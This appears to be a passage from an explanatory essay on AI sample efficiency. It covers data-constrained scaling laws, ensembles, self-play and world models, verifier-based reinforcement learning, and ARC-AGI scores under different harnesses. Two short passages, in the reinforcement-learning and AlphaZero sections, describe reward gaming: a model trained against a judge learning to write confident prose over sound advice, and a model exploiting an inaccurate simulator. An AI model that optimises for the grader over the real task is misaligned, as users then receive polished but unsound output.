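| Infinitely many | 7.1 times less | Infinite |

One proposed explanation for why people learn from less data than today's models is that their brains are bigger. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the brain at 100 trillion connections and leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a connection is worth about one parameter, models would have to grow 20-fold to match the brain. By the corrected formula, that would reduce the text they need by a factor of four. The essay argues that even infinitely many parameters would reduce that amount only by a factor of about ten, while people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models. It concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

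That reply understates how much size could help many real models, because the limit applies only to compute-optimal ones. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than is optimal for its size. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model would reach the same loss with about 90 billion tokens, about 170 times fewer than Meta used. But 90 billion is about 900 times the number of words a child has heard by age 12. If the formula holds, size alone can't explain the human advantage.

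The Chinchilla formula may not hold so far from the experiments it was fitted to. It implies that losing a given amount of text hurts every model equally. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports a test with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. In that test, losing text hurt large models more, probably because small ones couldn't make full use of the extra text.

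The paper compares the formula with laws in which model size and text interact. One of them, the Quanta law, had less than half the error:

L = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

With this law, the same three steps save at most a factor of about 2. The figure of 7 or 8.5 therefore depends heavily on the form of the equation, and no one can test it directly because that would require training an infinitely large model.

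The formula also describes a single model trained once on new text. The limit doesn't apply when a developer uses compute in other ways, such as repeating the text, combining several models or generating more text.

### Repeating the text

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that repeated text is almost as good as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value declines. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

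effective tokens = U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R\* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R\* is 15, four passes in total (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text, and more passes can never raise that above 16 times.

In practice, repeated passes over the same text eventually raise the loss, because the model starts to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. This is called overfitting. The equation does not account for overfitting, and so never predicts that another pass will do harm. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff's team acknowledged the problem and left out most of the runs that overfitted.

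Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text. Each extra pass harmed the models more than the last, especially large models trained on little text. The simplest version of their law therefore adds a penalty of P × R × N/U to the Chinchilla formula, where P measures how prone a training method is to overfitting.

The researchers tested a more detailed version by training the models that three laws recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so lower is better.

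| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Muennighoff's team recommended spending extra compute on more passes over the data rather than on larger models. Lovelace and colleagues trace this advice to constants that came from the Chinchilla experiments and fit the team's own runs poorly. When they refitted the constants, the two analyses agreed.

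### Five times less data from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues found that, with 200 million tokens and standard settings, more passes and larger models both stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then made two main changes:

| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Estimated data saving | Largest saving measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | – |
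| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep pushing the parameters back up, while peculiarities of one passage do so only occasionally, so the model is more likely to keep the general patterns. The usual setting is 0.1, but the two largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times as high. When weight decay was tuned for each model size, performance kept improving as models got larger.

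Lovelace and colleagues found that a setting of 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. It also made models worse when they were trained on the text only once, so a developer with plenty of text has good reason to use a lower setting.

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained each model on the same text, but with different starting parameters and a different order of examples. They cite a theory that this helps because, when several clues point to the right answer, a single model tends to learn only some of them, and separately trained models learn different ones. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Large ensembles worked best when each member made more passes over the text with less weight decay, even though that made the members overfit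 more. Averaging presumably cancels out some of their individual mistakes.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every member has to process every token. The researchers therefore distilled eight models, with 2.4 billion parameters in total, into one with 300 million. The ensemble generated new text, and the small model trained on a mixture of that and the original text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary model. Apparently, it takes more parameters to discover patterns in limited text than to store them. The generated text gives the small model many more examples of what the ensemble has learned.

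Even with a single teacher, a new model of the same size trained on the original text mixed with text from the teacher had a lower loss than the teacher. The generated text contained no new facts, so the gain must have come from making better use of the original 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation that the new model in effect combines what the teacher learned with what it learns on its own.

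They repeated the main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the fivefold saving would persist with more text. But each curve has only four points, most of which are extrapolations.

The paper also reports a much larger data saving when a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6% after training on 4 billion tokens, slightly better than the 39.2% of a single model trained on all 73 billion. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving. However, the single model used its developers' original settings, and processing less text per training step had by itself added 3.9 points to the result with 4 billion tokens. Some of the saving therefore probably comes from better settings, which might have helped the single model too.

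Weak baselines have exaggerated the benefits of other methods as well. Diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words, had seemed much better than ordinary language models when text was scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reproduced this at the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion models and 3.88 for ordinary ones. With strong weight decay, both improved and the difference nearly disappeared. Hiding random words still helped ordinary models a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

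### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The Slowrun is an open competition to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text, and one track has no limit on compute. In March 2026, the organisers announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Each model in the ensemble had 1.8 billion parameters, or 18 for every token of training text.

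*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ensemble of eight models that also needed only a tenth as much text. Each model made 32 passes over the text, for a total of 25.6 billion tokens across the ensemble. By the 6ND rule, this takes 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In the second half of training, the models also ran a third of their layers five times for each token, which raises the total to about 4.6 × 10²⁰. A single model of the same size trained once on a billion new tokens would need 1.1 × 10¹⁹. The ensemble therefore used about 40 times as much compute with a tenth of the text, and the ratio would be higher if the single model were smaller.

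The choice of baseline makes the Slowrun's data saving look larger than the fivefold saving Kim and colleagues found. The Slowrun compares entries with nanochat, a cheap training recipe that reads the text once, whereas Kim and colleagues used a tuned baseline that already repeated the text. According to Q Labs, the competition's starting entry took 47 minutes on eight H100 chips, cost about $12 and reached a loss of 3.402. On Mandal and colleagues' comparison curve, nanochat reaches that loss with about 390 million tokens, so the starting entry was already nearly four times as data-efficient.

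Mandal and colleagues later increased the saving with a way to build an ensemble that takes less computing. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during a single run and save a copy of the model each time the rate reaches its lowest point. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before it, and they use text held back from training to set how much weight each copy gets. The method matched the eight-model ensemble after 56 passes instead of 256.

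The saving rose to 12-fold with 256 passes, but almost four times as many passes (960) raised it only to 12.9-fold. The improvement in loss was also small. The loss on the comparison curve falls by only 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so a slight improvement counts as a lot of extra text. The best result at 256 passes averages 128 copies of the model, all of which have to run to produce each token. Distillation might solve this, but the researchers didn't try it.

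After 960 passes over roughly as much language as a child hears by age 12, the ensemble correctly answered 49% of ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. It had learned more from that text than a standard model would, but it still scored far lower than a competent pupil would.

### One law for scarce compute and scarce data

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, propose a law that covers both shortages:

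L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of distinct original tokens, and D′ is the number of extra tokens, which are repeated or paraphrased. η is the value of an extra token, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as a new one). With no extra tokens, this is the Chinchilla formula. As D′ grows, the loss approaches the lowest level that the original text allows for that size of model.

The value of extra tokens falls in the same way as in Muennighoff and colleagues' equation, except that R\*, the most that extra tokens can be worth as a multiple of the original tokens, is no longer constant. It shrinks as models get larger and as the number of original tokens per parameter rises. The researchers fitted the law to models with 14 to 600 million parameters and up to 30 billion original tokens. The table gives the fitted R\* at 20 original tokens per parameter.

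| Parameters | Repeating the text | Paraphrasing it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

If the trend holds, a model with 7 billion parameters could get no more from unlimited repetition than from 1.5 times as much new text, and almost nothing from paraphrases. The margins of error are wide, and the last row is for a model more than ten times larger than any in the experiment.

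Kim and colleagues' prediction of a constant fivefold saving seems to conflict with this, but their models had far more parameters relative to their data. The largest had seven parameters per token, whereas the table assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues' law also predicts that repetition is very useful when a model has so many parameters per token. It would be a mistake to apply the fivefold saving to a leading model that has many tokens per parameter.

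### Can generated text stretch a fixed corpus?

For the paraphrases, Qin and colleagues had a separate language model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document as questions, mathematics problems, tables or lists of frequently asked questions. Small models gained a lot from this. Some of the gain may have come from outside the original text, because the rewriting model could add things it had learned from its own training data. That might also explain why larger models gained less, since they could have learned from the original text most of what the rewriting model had learned. The researchers didn't count the compute used for rewriting.

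They also cite earlier studies in which rephrased web pages made training about 3 times faster, or 5 to 10 times faster when about 30% of the text was rephrased. But a model can learn faster from clearer text even when there is plenty of it, so faster training doesn't mean the model needs less original text. Kim and colleagues' distillation experiment was very small, but it is better evidence that generated text can help a model learn more from a fixed corpus, because the teacher models were trained on only the same 200 million tokens.

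### What the exchange rate would buy

In the most favourable result so far, using roughly 40 times the compute reduced the text needed tenfold, starting from 100 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 150,000 times that many tokens, and no one has publicly shown a similar reduction at that scale.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment, which used a different method. Its models ran the same layers several times for each token, which adds compute but no parameters. With up to a billion parameters and 155 billion training tokens, these models reached a given level of performance with fewer tokens than ordinary ones. The benefit shrank with more repetitions, and in some models it eventually reversed. Still, the experiment is evidence that extra compute can reduce the amount of training text needed, even well beyond the scale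 of the Slowrun.

If developers could achieve the full tenfold saving with their largest models, growth in their demand for text would cancel it out in about 1.8 years at the recent rate of 3.7-fold a year. The extra compute needed for the saving would equal about 2.3 years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. The saving would postpone a shortage of text, but developers would soon need another saving, and the Slowrun results suggest that more passes alone wouldn't provide it.

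## Can reinforcement learning turn computing power into useful experience?

Reinforcement learning lets a developer use compute to produce new experience, because the system learns from its own attempts. Repeating and rewriting text, by contrast, only gets more out of an existing collection. Reinforcement learning works better when a computer can run each attempt and judge the result with little computation.

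### AlphaZero made its own data

Games are the easiest case. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without any human games. It started with the rules and random moves, then repeated four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
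2. Guided by these outputs, the program simulates 800 lines of play and favours the move that did best in them.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to what the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

The search chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate.

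| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games against itself | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time per move | 40 milliseconds | 80 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |

Five thousand of Google's first-generation AI chips played the games while 64 newer chips trained the network, so most of the hardware was producing data. At 40 milliseconds a move, 5,000 chips can make about 4 billion chess moves in nine hours. With 800 simulations per move, that is about 3 trillion simulated lines of play. The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

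AlphaZero learned from 44 million games, which would take a person about 5,000 years to play at one game an hour without a break. It learned very little from each game by human standards, but it could play games so quickly that this hardly mattered.

This worked because a computer can simulate chess exactly and almost instantly, using the rules to work out each new position and determine who won. Few tasks outside games can be simulated this well. If each simulated line of play had taken one second of a real robot's time, training for chess would have taken about 100,000 robot-years. A fast but inaccurate simulator wouldn't solve the problem, because the program could learn tricks that work only in the simulator.

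### How a learned world model replaces real trials

When nobody can write down the rules, a program can try to learn them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a system that builds its own simulator, or world model, while it plays:

1. The program plays the real game for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what it scored.
2. One network condenses each screen into a short list of numbers. A second learns to predict the next list and the reward from the current list and an action. Training corrects these predictions against what really happened.
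3. Before each action, the program tries several possibilities in the world model, follows the promising ones a few steps further and estimates the score it would get from there.
4. It takes the best action in the real game, and trains itself to pick such actions without a search.
5. It goes back over old recordings with its improved model and works out what it should have done.

One real step can therefore support many imagined ones, but errors build up over a sequence of imagined steps. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, 15 steps in a row would all be right 86% of the time, but 200 steps would all be right only 13% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on rewards from the real game early in training, when the model is still poor.

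They tested the system on Atari 100k, a set of 26 old video games in which a program gets 100,000 steps of practice at each game, or about two hours of play. Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and beat the human score in 15 games. The results varied enormously:

| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised |
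|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack account for about 40% of the total used to calculate the mean, so the median is a better summary. The program does best in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. In Private Eye, points are rare and a player has to explore for a long time to find them. A world model can't predict a reward the program has never encountered, so imagined play helps little at first. People start with useful expectations about such games.

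Some of these failures have known remedies. An earlier program called BBF scored 25.5 on Freeway with the same amount of practice. DeepMind's Agent57, which also gets rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, though with far more than two hours of play.

Better algorithms have improved sample efficiency on this test. With the same two hours of practice, the median score rose from 0.14 for SimPLe, a 2019 program, to 1.09 for the first EfficientZero in 2021, and then to 1.29 for EfficientZero V2. Compute also doesn't have to rise as fast as performance. On simulated robot tasks, EfficientZero V2 used 32 imagined states for each decision, while a rival system called TD-MPC2 used 9,216 and did about as well.

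### Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from recordings

EfficientZero V2 still has to practise in the real game. Similar practice by a robot in the physical world would be slow and possibly dangerous. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, without practising in the game itself.

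Diamonds are a hard target because a player first has to gather wood, make tools and mine better materials. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version had already found diamonds without human data, but that version had up to 100 million steps of live play, or about 58 days of continuous play at 20 steps a second.

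Dreamer 4 trained in three phases:

1. It learned to predict the next frames of the recordings from the earlier frames and the player's actions. This produced the world model.
2. It learned to imitate the recorded players on 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool, and to predict when a player would complete one.
3. It practised inside the world model. Starting from moments in the recordings, it imagined what would happen if it acted, estimated its own rewards and made successful behaviour more likely.

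Hafner and colleagues then ran 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A system built on Google's Gemma 3, a model already trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in only 11%. OpenAI's earlier VPT system, which learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, hardly got beyond making sticks.

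This is strong evidence that practice in a learned simulator can work without any live trials. But the system is far worse at finding diamonds than an experienced player, with only seven successes in a thousand hours. People also helped by labelling events in the recordings and giving the system the order of the intermediate tasks. The world model uses only the previous 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

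The recordings needn't all include the player's actions. When the researchers provided all the video but only 100 hours of mouse and keyboard data, the world model got 85% of the benefit of the full action data by one measure of picture accuracy and 100% by another. It could also predict the effects of actions fairly well in parts of the game where its training data included only video. A model might therefore learn how the world behaves from ordinary video, which is plentiful, and need much less data on what a particular robot's movements do. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot recordings and got realistic predictions, but they didn't use those predictions to train a robot.

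### Do imagined games count as practice?

Whether these systems are sample-efficient depends partly on whether imagined experience counts. In an online discussion, Byrnes pictures someone saying that AlphaZero needed only 100 of its 40 million games to learn the rules, and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head". He replies that the 40 million games would still be an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that people largely stop taking in their surroundings while they imagine or remember things. Imagined practice therefore replaces real experience for people instead of adding to it.

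The arithmetic supports Byrnes. A person who imagined one game a minute for 16 hours a day would need 114 years to play 40 million games. Another participant suggested that people might run much faster simulations unconsciously. Byrnes finds this implausible, but neither gave much evidence.

The reply is that only real experience is scarce. A robotics company won't mind if its system needs a billion imagined grasps, as long as it needs few real ones. Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful and important when a developer has plenty of compute and strictly limited data, but he objects to using them to compare machines with people. Two hours of play is the relevant figure for someone who has to pay for real trials, but it doesn't show that EfficientZero V2 learns as a person does.

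### Language models and checkable problems

Developers of reasoning models use a method closer to AlphaZero's. They choose problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at the same problem, each with its own reasoning.
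2. A checking program, called a verifier, gives each attempt a mark, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Training subtracts the average mark from each attempt's mark. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

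The verifier serves the same purpose as the rules of chess, so the method needs no learned world model. The model can work through thousands of problems without anyone writing out a solution.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* therefore describes reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data. A developer uses compute to generate attempts, picks out the good ones with the verifier and trains the model to predict them, much as with text from the web. This is largely right, though in the steps above the model also learns from failures. The attempts also come from the model, so they expose its mistakes, which other people's text may not.

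Generating experience through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, an attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens and received a single score, whereas in pretraining every token provides a correction. Their longest run involved at least 15 million attempts at about 52,000 problems, an average of nearly 300 per problem.

As with other learning from rewards, the model has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. Here it also needs some failures, because if all 16 attempts get the same mark, every adjusted mark is zero. The chance of getting a useful mixture depends on how good the model already is:

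| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance that 16 attempts give a mixture |
|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% |

The main training run and worked examples from experts must first get a model far enough up this table. Success on easier problems can then bring harder ones within reach. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, an experiment in which long training led a small model to solution methods beyond its original abilities. Reinforcement learning can therefore add abilities, but it needs a starting point. AlphaZero avoided this difficulty because even random play sometimes produces a win.

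### What ten times more practice buys

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 hours of chip time measuring the returns to reinforcement learning. They found that the pass rate on new problems of the same kind followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value they found for their best method, the model gets 10% of the possible gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, after which more practice on the same problems adds almost nothing.

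The curve predicted results well. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly forecast the next 50,000. They also found several ways to raise the ceiling:

- Doing one part of the calculation with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison.
- Letting the model write longer attempts slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling.
- A larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters after using only a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

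The last result suggests that reinforcement learning adds to the value of a large main training run rather than replacing it. However, these results cover only mathematics and a little programming, and the researchers mostly tested the models on problems from the same collection they trained them on. Scores also rose with compute on a separate mathematics competition.

A newer study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), finds that most training runs end before performance levels off. Until that point, a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points fits just as well. In mathematics, both laws gave reliable forecasts up to twice the compute used to fit them. Forecasts for programming and planning were less dependable. Researchers know much less about how far the returns to reinforcement learning extend than they do about the main training run, where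 Kaplan's law held over eight orders of magnitude.

Expanding reinforcement learning also took little compute at first. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its main training run. Ten times more reinforcement learning would raise total compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to nearly four times the compute of the main run. A developer can therefore make the first large increase fairly easily, but later ones require large amounts of compute that it could use for other things.

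### More practice or more thinking?

Extra compute can also go into inference, or running the trained model, for example by letting it reason longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains how Toby Ord compared inference with reinforcement learning, using a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord took the slope for reinforcement learning to be half the slope for inference, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

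The estimate is very sensitive to the slopes. If the gains were exactly 60 and 33 points, it would be about 4,300. If reinforcement learning became twice as effective per tenfold increase in compute, the estimate would fall from 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI argues that such an improvement could well happen. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Khatri and colleagues found that the best method in their experiments had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though they used far less compute than OpenAI. Ord found that comparisons between later OpenAI models broadly agreed with his figure, but those models also differed in other ways. The figure of 10,000 is best treated as a rough estimate for one early model.

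Even at Ord's exchange rate, reinforcement learning can be worth the money if the model answers enough questions, because the developer pays for the training only once. But Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make use of longer answers, so developers get much of the benefit only by paying more for each answer.

Epoch AI largely agrees, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference. It expects the cost of running models to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability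 falls 5- to 10-fold each year. The newest abilities would still be expensive when they first appear.

### Slow, costly and uncheckable tasks

A developer can afford fifteen million attempts when each one is a page of mathematics generated on a chip. If each attempt cost $100 in materials or a person's time, the same training would cost $1.5 billion. Slow results also limit learning, because even if a developer runs many attempts at once, the model gets only one round of corrections a year when each attempt takes a year to show a result. Testing a drug or a business strategy may be both slow and expensive.

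Other tasks are hard to check however much a developer spends, because no program can mark a legal report or a research plan simply right or wrong. A developer can ask experts to write scoring guides, or train a second model to act as judge. But the first model then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge scores confident prose above sound advice, training with more compute will make the first model write more confidently.

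A learned world model could help with slow and costly tasks by replacing most of the real attempts. For language models, this has so far been limited to narrow cases. The essay Byrnes was responding to mentions simulated patients in a medical system from Google and simulated users in the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2, and says that no one has demonstrated a general world model broad enough for the tasks language models do. One reason is that running code is usually easier and more accurate than predicting what it would do. In areas such as medicine, where real attempts are expensive, developers would first need enough real cases to build the simulator and check that its patients behave like real ones.

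## How quickly do trained models learn new tasks?

Reinforcement learning mostly happens before a developer releases a model. A user may then want the model to do something new but have only a few examples or a short set of instructions to give it. For that user, a model that learned well from so little would be very sample-efficient, however much data its training had used.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

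In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He didn't count skill itself, because a developer with enough data can buy a high score on almost any single task. For each task, his formula gives credit roughly in proportion to

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Experience is the information a system receives about the task while it learns. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has seen. A program that plays by looking up stored moves therefore gets almost no credit, however well it plays.

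Chollet defines these terms by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate such lengths in general, so the formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests.

### Can expensive training produce a fast learner?

GPT-3 was the first large-scale demonstration of in-context learning. It got 34% of three-digit additions right with no examples, 66% after one worked example and 80% after 50, with no change to its parameters. Larger models also gained more from the examples than smaller ones. The GPT-3 team found fewer than 1% of the test sums in the training text, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. But its training text certainly included addition, and the examples may have done little more than show which task to do. The team left open whether the model was learning new tasks or recognising ones it had already learned.

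Earlier training can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a thousand rules could explain the data, and each example eliminates half of those that remain. The learner will need about ten examples to find the right rule. If training has already narrowed the rules to eight, it will need three.

Earlier experience helps teenagers learn to drive quickly, but Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm could learn as quickly, even after 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books. An essay he was discussing gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That is still far more practice than a teenager gets, so Byrnes and the essay disagree less than it seems.

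### What the ARC tests measure

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test learning on tasks that are new to everyone. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. In one public task, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second, every area enclosed by green has turned yellow. Solving this requires only a basic grasp of shapes and of inside and outside.

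There have been three versions, which *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and a yearly competition.

- ARC-AGI-1 (2019) tests whether a system can find a rule from a few examples. People take about 30 seconds per task.
- ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds.
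- ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, and then plan how to reach it.

The third version scores each level by how many actions the model took compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first three gets at most 40%.

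To limit costs, the foundation stops a model after it has taken five times as many actions as a human usually takes. A model that finished every level at that limit would still score about 4%. The scores of 0.5% and below at launch therefore mean that models failed to finish most games, rather than finishing them slowly.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. The test measures sample efficiency but not compute use.

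A typical person may not be able to solve all of the tasks, even though the foundation claims that people can solve 100% of them. Ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the foundation considered using a game if at least two people finished it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on one set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 64% on another.

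### The scores so far

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, while developers greatly increased training compute. Scores then rose quickly as developers introduced reasoning models, and the leading models of 2026 reach 98.5%.

Models reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 much faster. Most of the scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the cost for Opus 4.8 comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

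| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | about 3% | – |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | – |

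The competition uses a separate private set of tasks, and entries must run offline. According to the winner's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Fields Model used open-source AI. High scores no longer require access to a leading company's model.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to a model and returns its moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The provider adapter uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest scores for the standard harness.

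| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

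TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared scores from different harnesses: 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

It is less obvious which harness is fairer to people and machines. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably makes a model's situation more like a person's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not tools made for the benchmark. OpenAI had found in July that two such settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

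Memory also seems to matter more than thinking longer about each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best standard score.

At its highest reasoning setting in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient.

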